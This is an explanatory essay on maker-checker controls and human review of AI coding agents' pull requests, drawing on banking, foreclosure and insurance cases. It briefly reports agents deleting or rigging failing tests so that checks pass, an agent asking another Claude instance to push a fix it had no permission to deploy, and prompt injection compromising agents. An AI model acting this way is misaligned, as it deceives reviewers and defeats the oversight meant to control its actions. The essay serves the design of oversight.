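# Maker-checker controls and human approval of AI coding agents' pull requests

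## The maker-checker rule and the pull request

Banks and accounting departments use the maker-checker rule to control transactions. One person, the maker, prepares a transaction, and a different person, the checker, must approve it before it takes effect. For example, if a clerk enters a $12,000 transfer, a colleague must check the entry and release it. Bankers also call this the four-eyes principle.

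Software teams have a similar arrangement. A programmer proposes a change to shared code by submitting a pull request, and many teams require a colleague to approve it before it becomes part of that code. Increasingly, the maker is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and submits code with little step-by-step direction, while the checker is still a person. Anthropic's AI model Claude writes about 80% of the code that enters the company's codebase, according to Jason Clinton, its deputy security chief, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. That share is presumably among the highest at any company, since Anthropic builds the agent.

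Whether the human approval does any work in this arrangement depends on things that accountants settled long ago for payments.

### Separation of duties

Maker-checker is one use of separation of duties (many accountants say "segregation"), which means dividing a task so that no one person can complete it alone. The Washington State Auditor's Office, in its *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021), splits the work of paying suppliers into four roles: authorising orders and payments, recording them in the ledger, holding the assets (printing and mailing the checks, or receiving the goods), and reconciling the bank account with the books. If a local government has enough staff, the office advises giving each person only one role.

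These duties are separated because a person who held two of them could commit fraud alone. Someone who holds the cash and also keeps the ledger can take money and adjust the record to match. Someone who enters invoices and also controls the list of approved suppliers can invent a company and bill for it, so Washington's example of a strict policy bars payables clerks from adding or editing suppliers.

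Separation helps against honest mistakes as well as theft. For mistakes, the arithmetic is simple:

*share of items with an uncaught error = share the maker gets wrong × share of those errors the checker misses*

If the maker gets 2% of entries wrong and the checker misses 10% of those, 0.2% get through, or one in 500. Most of the difficulty is in the checker's miss rate, because it applies only to the items the maker got wrong, and those may well be the confusing ones. A checker who works from the maker's figures will probably repeat the maker's mistake, which pushes the miss rate towards 100%. At 100%, the second signature does not reduce the error rate at all. The extreme case is rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal.

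The maker-checker rule makes fraud harder because a thief needs an accomplice, but two or more employees may still collude. For this reason, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, concedes that separating duties cannot fully stop managers from overriding controls. It does so in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the main rulebook for US federal agencies. GAO also accepts that some offices have too few people to separate every duty, and tells their managers to design other controls instead.

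### One supplier payment

Suppose a town's buyer issues a $12,000 purchase order for 40 park benches at $300 each. A receiving clerk at the depot counts and records 38 benches, but the supplier's invoice bills for 40.

The maker is the accounts payable clerk, who enters the supplier, invoice number, amount and account to charge into the payment system. Most payment software uses the invoice number to spot duplicates, so the Washington State Auditor's Office wants a fixed style for its punctuation and capitals. Without one, a town might enter the same bill as "INV-107" and "inv107" and pay it twice.

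The checker then does what accountants call a three-way match, comparing quantity and price across the order, the receiving report and the invoice. Here the match fails on quantity. The depot received 38 benches, for which the town owes $11,400, so the checker sends the entry back. The checker doesn't need special insight or more skill than the clerk to catch the error, but does need a count by somebody at the depot who had no part in the entry.

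Once the supplier has corrected the bill, the checker approves it and a third person releases the money. A supervisor compares the report of scheduled payments with the report of payments actually issued, to confirm that nobody altered anything in between. At the end of the month, yet another person reconciles the bank statement with the books. AGA, an American association of government accountants, similarly recommends that whoever prepares paper checks should neither sign them nor reconcile the account.

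Public bodies divide these duties in slightly different ways. Under the University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual*, no single employee may issue the purchase order, match the receiving evidence and the invoice, and authorise the payment. The Arizona General Accounting Office's *Purchasing & Accounts Payable* (2024) calls for three different people to handle purchasing, receiving and payables.

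The checker's comparison is a preventive control because it happens before the money leaves, while reconciliation is a detective control that finds errors afterwards. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, since they are generally more cost-effective and work well against fraud and improper payments. The value of a detective control depends on how quickly errors are corrected once found. The Reserve Bank of India (2026), for instance, gives commercial banks at most 24 hours from receiving a settlement file to reconcile their digital payments. When a preventive control would be better but is not feasible, GAO advises strengthening detective controls and running them faster. This roughly applies to a software team that cannot read every change before merging it.

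### Where the rule came from

Banks first applied dual control to physical things, such as vaults that open only with two people's keys or combinations. Supervisors later wrote the rule into general standards, including the *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998). The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, issued the framework and still lists it as current.

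The rule entered computer security in 1987, in a paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. Security research then focused heavily on military needs, especially controlling who could read secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses usually worry more about whether their records are accurate. *Commercial Security*, a text on Cambridge University's computer science site, explains that people can check a stock list or ledger by counting the physical stock or money. Computer scientists, auditors and government agencies met that October to discuss the paper, as recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

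In the Clark-Wilson model, users can access protected data only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. An administrator draws up that list so that no single user can complete every step of a sensitive task. Each program also writes to a log. Almost forty years ago, Clark and Wilson extended the maker-checker rule to the programs themselves, at least on paper, by barring anyone who certifies a program as correct from running it on live data. Otherwise, someone could steal money by changing the program that pays invoices, without having to forge an invoice.

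### From task to merge

An agent's pull request begins with a task from a developer, such as fixing an address form that won't let customers in Ireland save their postcode. The agent creates a branch (a separate working copy of the code), edits the files, runs some tests and submits the pull request with a description of what it did. The hosting platform displays the diff, which shows the lines that the pull request adds, removes or alters. Automated tests run, and a reviewer reads the diff and either asks for changes or approves. Branch protection, a group of platform settings, blocks the merge until the required approvals are in place and the tests designated as required checks have passed. The merge puts the change into the shared code, and on many teams the new version reaches customers soon after.

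*Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) traced 29,585 pull requests from five AI coding tools through this sequence. The agents did much of the work but hardly ever decided whether to merge. The process therefore follows maker-checker in form, and its steps match the maker and checker roles fairly well.

| Supplier payment | Agent's pull request |
|---|---|
| Buyer issues a purchase order | Developer writes the task |
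| Clerk enters the invoice | Agent writes the diff and the description |
| Checker matches invoice, order and receiving report | Reviewer compares the diff with the task and looks at the test results |
| A third person releases the money | A person or an automatic rule merges the change |
| Someone reconciles the bank account | The team watches the running software and handles bug reports |

The third row is weak because a pull request has no equivalent of the person at a depot who counts what was delivered. The test results come closest, but the agent may have written the tests.

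An approval must meet the five conditions below to be a real check, and the bench payment meets all of them. No accounting standard lists them in quite this form, but each has a counterpart in the practices above.

### 1. A separate person with separate interests

The Arizona General Accounting Office has state agencies score themselves from 1 to 5 on whether they monitor approval paths so that employees cannot approve their own documents. The checker also needs to have no stake in whether the item is approved. For example, a buyer who urgently needs benches for a summer fair is a poor choice to check the invoice for them.

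A human reviewer is a different party from the agent, but that doesn't settle who counts as the maker. A developer who wrote the task, steered the agent and wants the feature released soon is much more like a maker than a checker. If that developer also approves the pull request, one person has carried the change through alone. Whether this is possible depends on the platform's rules. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, only 21% reported relying on another developer when they review agent-written code. Under the maker-checker rule, then, using an agent can take a person out of the process, because a change that once had a human author and a human reviewer may now have one person who reviews it and does part of the author's work.

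An agent has no bank account or debts, so it lacks a human maker's usual motives for embezzlement. Clinton worries instead about agents that an attacker has compromised, including through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent will read. A change made by a compromised agent may serve the attacker's interests.

AI agents can also do something similar to colluding. Anthropic had an agent that responded to incidents and could write documents, post in company channels and read production logs, but could not deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it messaged a second Claude instance that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught this. This is only one incident, but a chat message was enough to begin combining permissions that were meant to be separate. Splitting duties between agents will probably give weak protection wherever one agent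 can pass requests to another, which would make a human gate after both of them more important.

### 2. Independent evidence

Independent evidence is something the maker did not produce that the checker compares with the work. In the bench example, it was the depot's count. Similarly, to guard against fraudulent emails, the Washington State Auditor's Office advises clerks to contact the supposed sender using details already on file before acting on a request. A phone number in the suspicious email is worthless as evidence because the fraudster supplied it.

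With a pull request, the agent usually supplies the diff, the description and many of the tests. GitHub warns in *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* that some agents respond to a failing test by deleting it, skipping the step or altering the command so that it always reports success. The reviewer then sees passing results that the maker arranged. GitHub advises reviewers to block any change that weakens the tests without an explicit justification, and to require, for any nontrivial logic change, a new test that fails on the old code. A test that passes on both the old and the new code doesn't show that the change fixed anything. The agent may still write the new test, but the test has to fail on code that existed before the agent started, so the reviewer has at least one point of comparison that the agent didn't create.

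Reviewers can also check the code against the task. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 63% of the developers compared the agent's output with the requirements and 38% relied on automated tests. But a two-sentence task leaves most decisions open, such as whether the Irish postcode should be compulsory and what happens to addresses already on file. The agent makes these decisions, and the diff shows the resulting code but not that there was a choice. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), which draws lessons for software teams from the philosophy of AI agents, recommends that the pull request description list every choice the task did not specify. That seems sensible, though nobody has tried the paper's recommendations on working teams. The agent, as maker, would also write the list, so any choice it left out would stay hidden.

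The condition therefore predicts that reviewers will do reasonably well on agent errors that contradict the task or break a pre-existing test, but badly on errors in behavior the task didn't specify.

### 3. Enough skill and time

Checking a ledger entry can be as simple as seeing that 38 is less than 40, which takes a minute and very little training. Judging a diff takes knowledge of the language, the surrounding system and often its history. GitHub describes the agent as a contributor with no knowledge of a team's past incidents or of operational constraints that aren't written down in the code, so the reviewer has to supply that knowledge. Of the 201 developers who answered the question in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review and 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Only 2% said that reviewing agents' code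 was generally not challenging. GitHub also cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, in which agent-written code brought more redundancy than human code, but reviewers felt better about approving it. If that holds generally, how comfortable reviewers feel is a poor guide to how well they are checking the code.

Review load is the number of items each checker must decide on in a given time. GitHub offers a ten-minute plan for reviewing an agent's pull request, including three minutes to trace one important path through the code from input to output. GitHub also says one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch. Reviewing those sessions at ten minutes each would take two hours, and most paths in each change would still be untraced.

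By the earlier formula, a team that merges 100 changes a week, five of them faulty, lets one fault through each week if its reviewers miss one in five. Clinton reports that Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If this imaginary team's output grew by the same factor, its people and agents would produce 40 faulty changes a week, and eight would get through even if the reviewers stayed just as careful. With an eighth of the time for each change, the reviewers would probably miss a larger share. If they missed half, 20 would get through. Under the maker-checker rule, uncaught faults should therefore grow faster than volume unless the team adds checkers, drops some items from human review or makes each item easier to check.

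*(No) Separation of Concerns* favours making pull requests easier to review by keeping agent-written ones small enough for one reviewer to read, and bringing in a second reviewer when a change involves a choice that the task left open. Small changes are surely easier to understand, but they do not reduce the total amount of code to read. A reviewer with sixty small pull requests in the queue may be no better off than one with ten large ones.

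### 4. Power to refuse without penalty

A checker who cannot realistically say no only adds delay. In accounting, pressure to approve can come from requests for rushed payments. The Washington State Auditor's Office suggests sending these requests to someone of higher rank, partly because this discourages people from making them.

Refusing an agent's pull request should be easier than refusing a colleague's, because it doesn't throw away a week of someone's work or offend anyone, and a new draft takes little effort. GitHub supplies a short refusal for reviewers to copy, which asks for a large pull request to be split into smaller ones. But people are still waiting for the change. Clinton recalls that once most of Anthropic's developers were running several agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as humans could review code. In that situation, everyone can see who is holding up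 the work. Refusal can also waste the reviewer's effort. GitHub describes reviewers who write careful comments, only to find that the agent stops responding or misses the point entirely.

With an agent as the maker, the reviewer should face less social pressure but more pressure from the schedule. Which has more effect probably depends on whether managers count a rejected change as work done or as lost output. The approval rate alone can't show whether review is working, because a reviewer who approves 300 changes in a row may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading. One way to tell is to plant errors and check whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's security team tests its AI reviewers this way by trying to insert malicious changes, and a company could in principle test human reviewers the same way.

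### 5. A record that ties the approval to a person and to the exact item

An approval for 40 benches at $300 doesn't cover 60 at $350, so the Arizona General Accounting Office expects changes to an order's quantity or price to go through the same approval as the original. The supervisor's comparison of scheduled with issued payments helps ensure that the payments made match what was approved. Tying an approval to the person who gave it depends on simple habits, such as not sharing passwords and locking the terminal before leaving the desk.

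Software can tie an approval to the exact item reviewed better than paper can. Git, the system that most teams use to store code, labels each version with a long number computed from its contents. Any edit produces a different number, so an approval can attach to one version. This helps only if the platform cancels the approval when new code arrives, which depends on the team's settings. Cancelling matters more with agents than with people, since an agent can push a revision within minutes of a comment, possibly after the reviewer has looked for the last time.

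The record is less reliable about who acted. An agent often works through a developer's own account, so the log shows the developer's name beside the agent's actions. Clinton recommends giving every agent its own identity, with only the permissions its job needs, which would fix the maker's side of the record. The checker's side has a separate gap. *Collaborator or Assistant?* distinguishes endorsement, where a person clearly accepts a particular change, from accountability, which is responsibility for the code once it is merged. A team can be accountable for code that no person clearly approved, because an automatic rule completed the merge. The record is therefore likely to show exactly which lines were merged and when, but often leave unclear whether anybody judged them.

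## Citibank's Revlon payment, approved by three people

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, the cosmetics company. By mistake, it also sent them about $894 million of its own money. Three people had approved the transaction, one more than maker-checker requires, and all three thought the $894 million would stay at the bank.

Citibank sued to get the money back, so the trial court examined what each of the three approvers had seen. In *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, sets out the trial court's findings almost minute by minute.

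### What Citibank meant to do

Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion in 2016. Citibank was the loan's agent, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. In August 2020, a few lenders were moving their share into a newer Revlon loan. To arrange this, Citibank planned to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far, then rebuild the old loan without the part that was moving.

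Flexcube, the bank's loan software, had no simple way to do this. The easiest and perhaps only way was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Flexcube would then pay all the lenders their interest, while staff directed the principal (the sum originally lent) to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank.

By default, Flexcube wired every payment to outside parties, since nearly all its transactions were of that kind. To keep the principal in the bank, staff had to enter the wash account's number in three fields: FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. Citibank's manual listed all three, but the three people handling the payment believed that PRINCIPAL alone was enough, an understandable mistake given the field's name. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020*, Judge Park (2022) describes the fields as "three cryptically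 named boxes".

### What each person saw

Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" approval. A maker entered the payment, a checker reviewed it, and an approver took a final look at the work of both. For the Revlon payment, the maker and checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, and the approver was a Citibank senior manager in Delaware.

The team got the go-ahead at 4:54 p.m. Between 5:15 and 5:45, the maker built the transaction, filling in only the PRINCIPAL field, and emailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account. The checker reviewed the entry, came to the same conclusion and passed it on to the approver, so both reviewers were told where the principal was going before they looked at the entry. The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

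When the checker went to release the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that "Funds will be sent out of the bank" and asked whether to continue. The warning didn't show the amount or whether the money was interest, principal or both. The checker expected the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "YES".

At 6:53 p.m. the maker sent the checker the supporting documents, including screenshots from Flexcube. The screenshots showed $7.8 million in interest and $894 million in principal under "Amount Paid". The maker saw nothing wrong because he thought the larger figure was the amount paid into the wash account.

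The three approvers had plenty of evidence, but most of it would have looked the same with or without the error, so it could not have exposed the error.

| Evidence | Could it have exposed the error? |
|---|---|
| The emails | No. The maker would have written the same thing about a correct entry. |
| The three fields | Yes, but only to someone who knew that all three mattered. |
| The warning | Probably not. The interest was leaving anyway, so a correct entry would presumably have triggered it too. |
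| The "Amount Paid" screenshots | Not to someone who counted a transfer to the wash account as a payment. |
| Money received from Revlon compared with money going out | Yes. Revlon had sent enough to cover the interest, and more than 100 times as much left the bank. |

Nobody made the last comparison before the money left. It required no knowledge of what FRONT and FUND do, and was much like comparing the depot's count of benches with the invoice. Checking the manual would also have worked.

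The payment comfortably met at least two of the five conditions for a real check. The maker and the approver were different people with different employers, and the record was good enough for a court to reconstruct the evening. But the approvals lacked independent evidence, and the three people arguably lacked the skill, since none of them knew how to do this job in Flexcube.

According to the court record, the error came from a shared misunderstanding and the design of the screens, not the number of payments to review. The team finished in little more than an hour, but the court describes no backlog and doesn't suggest that anyone skipped a step, unlike in the cases where employees signed foreclosure affidavits in bulk. Giving the Revlon checkers fewer payments to review would probably not have helped, because they could have spent much longer looking at the PRINCIPAL field and still approved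 the payment.

### The next morning

At about 9 a.m. the checker began a routine reconciliation, looking for "cash breaks" (differences between the previous day's credits and debits). He quickly found some surprisingly large ones, and at 9:37 he emailed the approver that the principal seemed to have gone out.

The reconciliation exposed the error while everyone involved still held the mistaken belief that caused it. The person who found the error had himself released the payment about 15 hours earlier, and he had learned nothing new about Flexcube overnight. He still wrote in his email that the principal "was set to wash", and he asked whether to report the problem to the technology team. The approver also suspected a technical fault and sent colleagues a message with the subject line "Urgent Wash Account Does not Work". The approver learned later that day that Flexcube was working and that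 the staff had left two fields blank.

Accountants normally want someone else to do the reconciling, to guard against fraud. But this was an honest mistake, and a new kind of evidence did more to catch it than the second and third people who reviewed the payment the night before.

The wires had already gone to 315 lenders when Citibank began sending recall notices at about 2:25 p.m. Managers acting for around 200 lenders returned some $385 million. Ten firms refused to return about $500 million, which greatly benefited their clients because the loan had been trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

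In 2021 the trial court ruled that the ten firms could keep the money, under a New York rule that sometimes protects creditors who receive a mistaken payment of a genuine debt. The Second Circuit threw out that judgment in September 2022 and sent the case back, because the firms had notice of the mistake and the loan was not due until 2023.

### Why three approvals gave little protection

Six-eye approval would miss only one error in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001) if each of the three people missed one in ten and their misses were independent. Independent here means that one person's miss doesn't make the others' more likely.

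Now suppose that 5% of errors rest on a belief that all three people share. Nobody catches those. The other 95% get through at the old rate of one in a thousand:

*share of errors that get through = 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 5.1%*

That is 51 times as many as before, and about 98% of them are shared errors. The 5% is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the true share at Citibank. But even if only 1% of errors were shared, about 1.1% would get through, which is still 11 times the original figure.

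Adding people soon stops helping:

| People who look at the payment | Errors that get through if all misses are independent | Errors that get through if 5% of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

When staff can share the same mistaken belief, a second person is well worth having, but a fourth would catch fewer than one extra error in a thousand. A reconciliation that finds 90% of errors regardless of what the staff believe would cut the share of undetected errors from 5.1% to about 0.5% if it were added after three approvals, although some of the money might be gone by then.

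Shared errors are also easy to overlook when a company tests its checkers. If a bank planted errors and scored each of these three people separately, it would find that each missed 14.5%. If it then multiplied the three rates, it would conclude that only 0.3% of errors get past all three people, when the true figure is about 17 times higher. To avoid this mistake, the bank would have to record which errors each person missed and check whether they were the same ones.

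### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citibank's parent company, Citigroup, made a nominally larger error when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times story.

In mid-March, a check for possible sanctions violations blocked four payments, totaling $280, to an escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. Technology staff told a payments employee to enter the payments by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The screen's amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the user had to delete. The employee left them in, and a second official assigned to check the transaction missed them too.

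Ninety minutes after the credit was posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citi reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank. A spokesperson told Sheryl Estrada of Fortune that a payment of that size could not have gone out. *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) also reports that the bank said its "detective controls" found the error and its preventive controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. Citi did not confirm the amount.

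In both errors, staff were using an awkward workaround for an unusual job, on a screen with a dangerous default. Flexcube wired the principal unless someone filled in three boxes, and the backup screen inflated the amount unless someone deleted the zeros. The approvers missed both errors, and someone later caught them by looking at the balances.

A shared belief explains the 2020 error much better than the 2024 one. In 2024, the official checking the $280 only had to compare it with the amount entered, which takes no special understanding of the software. Neither news report explains why that check failed. The official may never have looked at the amount, or it may have been hard to read on the screen.

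The cost of each mistake depended mostly on where the money was when somebody noticed it. In 2024 the mistake was between two of Citi's own ledger accounts, so the bank could reverse it. In 2020 the money had already reached other firms, and Citibank could use reconciliation only to work out how much to ask them to return.

Citi made other errors of this size. According to an internal report seen by the Financial Times, the bank had 10 "near misses" of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money, so the checks before processing presumably failed each time. Several former regulators and bank risk managers considered errors this large unusual in the industry. The count leaves out errors that nobody found and those where the bank never recovered the money, so it can't show how often reconciliation fails.

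### An agent's description and tests

A reviewer who relies on a coding agent's own description and tests is in much the same position as the Revlon approver. For example, an agent might be asked to fix the address form that won't let customers in Ireland save their postcode. Most Irish postcodes start with a letter and two digits, such as D02, but one Dublin district uses D6W. If the agent assumes that every postcode follows the usual pattern, it could write code that rejects D6W, add a test confirming that the form accepts D02, and describe the change as making Irish postcodes work.

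The test passes, and it meets GitHub's advice to require a new test that fails on the old code, since the old form rejected D02 as well. The reviewer sees a clear description and a passing test, which agree because the same mistaken belief produced both. A reviewer who checks only whether they agree will miss every error of this kind.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), a large study of GitHub pull requests, found that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to their diffs. This is some evidence that agents report their changes accurately, but it doesn't help with the postcode case. The Revlon maker's email was accurate in the same limited way. He had set PRINCIPAL to the wash account, as he said, but he was wrong about what that would do. A good description may even help a faulty change get approved, since earlier research cited in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency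 in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) links the quality of descriptions to acceptance rates.

The value of tests written by a model depends on what the model has seen when it writes them. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) compared tests that a model generated after faulty code with tests generated independently of it. The fault detection rate was 14% for tests written after the faulty code, significantly lower than for the independent ones. If that rate held for a team's pull requests, the agent's tests would flag 14 of every 100 faulty changes, and a reviewer who trusted the results would approve the other 86.

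*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) ran a similar comparison, giving models either a buggy or a corrected version of the same code and asking for tests. When the models saw the buggy version, only 2.98% of their tests were useful, meaning that they failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one. The models wrote many more tests that did the reverse. Such a test is worse than none, because it will fail when somebody later fixes the code. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to write more of these harmful tests from buggy code, so a more capable agent may not solve the problem.

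The 2.98% is a share of tests. One useful test is enough to expose a bug, so a large batch of tests may expose a larger share of bugs than 2.98%.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) shows how an error in code can spread to its tests. In its example, the buggy code compares two pieces of text using Java's built-in "equals" method, which can treat identical text as different if the program stores it in two different forms. A model given this code wrote a test that required the faulty behavior, as if it were intended.

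To catch such errors, the reviewer needs something like Citibank's comparison of money in and money out. The reviewer could write down a few expected results before opening the pull request, or run the new form on Irish addresses already in the customer database, which would probably include some from D6W. It should also help to have a model write the tests from the task alone, before any code exists, although the same model may well make the same mistake about postcodes. After the merge, the team could count the Irish addresses that the form rejects each day. Like the cash-break report, this count could reveal a problem even if nobody on the team had heard of D6W.

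## Foreclosure affidavits and insurance denials signed in bulk

The three people who approved the Revlon payment each looked at it but misunderstood what they saw. About a decade earlier, employees of American mortgage companies were signing sworn foreclosure statements so fast that they had almost no time to check them, a practice the press called "robo-signing". At the health insurer Cigna, software picked out claims to refuse and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna's case is the closer parallel to a coding agent's pull request because software was the maker.

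### What the signers swore to

In many US states, a lender must go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. The mortgage servicer, the company that collects the payments, submits an affidavit (a written statement under oath) stating who owns the loan and how much the borrower owes. Courts often order a foreclosure based mainly on that affidavit, without hearing a witness, according to the *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) by the Federal Reserve and two other federal banking regulators, the OCC and OTS.

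Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, one of the five largest servicers. In August 2009 he signed one about the loan of Nicole Bradbury, a Maine homeowner. He swore that the loan records were in his custody and control, and that a true copy of the note (the borrower's promise to pay) was attached. In June 2010, Bradbury's lawyer questioned him under oath about how he worked. *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010) is the transcript.

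An outside law firm wrote the affidavit and filled in the figures. Stephan's staff printed it, stamped his name on it and brought it to him in a folder. He compared the principal, interest, late charges and escrow balance with GMAC's loan system "in general terms", and checked the borrower's name, the due date and his own authority to sign. He didn't read the other paragraphs or check whether the note was attached, and he agreed that he did not know whether the rest of the affidavit was true. His staff then took it to a notary, but he never appeared before the notary himself.

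If he compared the figures with the loan system every time, as he testified, that was a real check, but it covered much less than he had sworn to.

### How long each document got

Stephan estimated his workload at 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day. Six months earlier, in the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), he had estimated 10,000 a month. At 400 documents per eight-hour day, he could spend at most an average of 72 seconds on each, and he also supervised 14 people.

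He estimated that each such affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, he could sign at most 96 in an eight-hour day. His estimate could be right only if these affidavits made up less than a quarter of his documents and the others, such as deeds and mortgage assignments, took no time.

In the earlier deposition, Stephan agreed that he took it at face value that his team had checked the documents, which may be why he felt comfortable signing quickly. He said the team did not verify the information in the system, because it relied on the outside lawyers to get it right. Several people handled each document, but most relied on the law firm that had written it.

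Erica Johnson-Seck, a vice president at OneWest Bank, signed even faster. In *The Deposition of Erica A. Johnson-Seck* (2009), she accepted an estimate of 750 documents a week. She didn't read each one before signing, but mostly checked the notary's wording and whether she could sign for the company named. She had shortened her signature to an "E", so each document took her no more than 30 seconds. But she also said she spent maybe ten minutes a day signing, which would be only four seconds per document at 150 documents a day. When the lawyer asked whether she took an oath before signing a sworn document, she replied, "What's a sworn document?" He explained that he meant an affidavit, and she said no.

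OneWest had other checks. An outside vendor reviewed the documents, and the bank's own quality staff had once checked the figures in every affidavit of debt. The bank cut that to 10% of affidavits because the staff were finding relatively few errors. Sampling can be sensible when errors are rare, but OneWest had measured the low error rate while staff were checking every affidavit, and people may prepare documents more carefully when they know all of them will be checked.

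Part of the load on OneWest's signers came from a stricter rule about who could sign, which gave them no more time to read. The vendor had been signing some of the documents itself until the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which ran the bank's failed predecessor for several months, objected. The bank's own staff then had to sign all the documents, just as the bank lost a couple of vice presidents and while Johnson-Seck's department had 17 vacancies.

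### What the regulators found

In late 2010, examiners visited 14 servicers that handled more than two-thirds of the market. They interviewed staff, read the companies' self-assessments and reviewed about 2,800 borrowers' files. Most of the servicers had sped up signing without ensuring that signers had checked the documents or knew the facts they were swearing to. Most also had too few staff, and the examiners criticised an "undue emphasis on quantitative production and timelines". The servicers' few internal audits missed the basic problems.

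The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers generally held the papers they needed to foreclose. At some servicers the amounts in the affidavits didn't match the records, but the differences were typically under $500, and slightly more than half of them did not hurt the borrower. The makers were right about the main point nearly every time, so signing without reading usually did no visible harm, which probably helped the practice last.

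A small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead, because the borrowers were protected by a law for military servicemembers, had just filed for bankruptcy, or had been approved for a trial of easier loan terms. In each case the amount owed could have been correct, so a signer who read only the figures would have missed the problem. Stephan testified that GMAC's system showed when a loan had been modified, but he didn't know whether his affidavits mentioned it.

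The regulators warned that they had seen too few files to estimate how many foreclosures were wrongful. They issued enforcement orders requiring all 14 servicers to have adequate staffing, training and quality control, and to oversee law firms and vendors more closely. Each servicer also had to hire an independent firm to do the checks that the signers had skipped, by reviewing the foreclosures pending in 2009 and 2010, and to compensate borrowers harmed by the servicer's errors. By April 2012 the orders covered 16 companies, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review*. From January 2013, 15 of them reached agreements that replaced these slow, expensive reviews with payments and other help for borrowers.

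### Cigna's doctors and the PxDx list

American health insurers can refuse to pay for a test they consider medically unnecessary, but in many states a doctor employed by the insurer must review the claim first. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, uses internal records and interviews with former staff to describe how Cigna handled some of these reviews.

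Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", used a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which the company would pay for each. If the diagnosis on a claim wasn't listed for that test or treatment, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director to sign. In maker-checker terms, the software was the maker and the doctor was the checker, so approving the software's work meant refusing to pay the claim.

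Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if that doctor had done nothing else, each claim could have had only about ten seconds. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

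Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the team that created the system, said its purpose was to make denials cheap. An ordinary denial went through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims than to review them. Cigna added a nerve test to the list, for example, after its staff estimated in 2014 that this would let it deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Reviewing those claims properly would have cost almost $3.6 million even at $200 each, so Cigna would save money only if its doctors did very little.

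Patients could appeal, which gave Cigna a detective control of sorts, but the company expected only 5% of them to do so. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would stand whether they were right or wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

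### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that PxDx exists to speed up payment for routine screenings and that all the reviews take place after the patient has had the care. According to a company statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

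Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its answer to their latest complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarised its case, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" before approving a denial.

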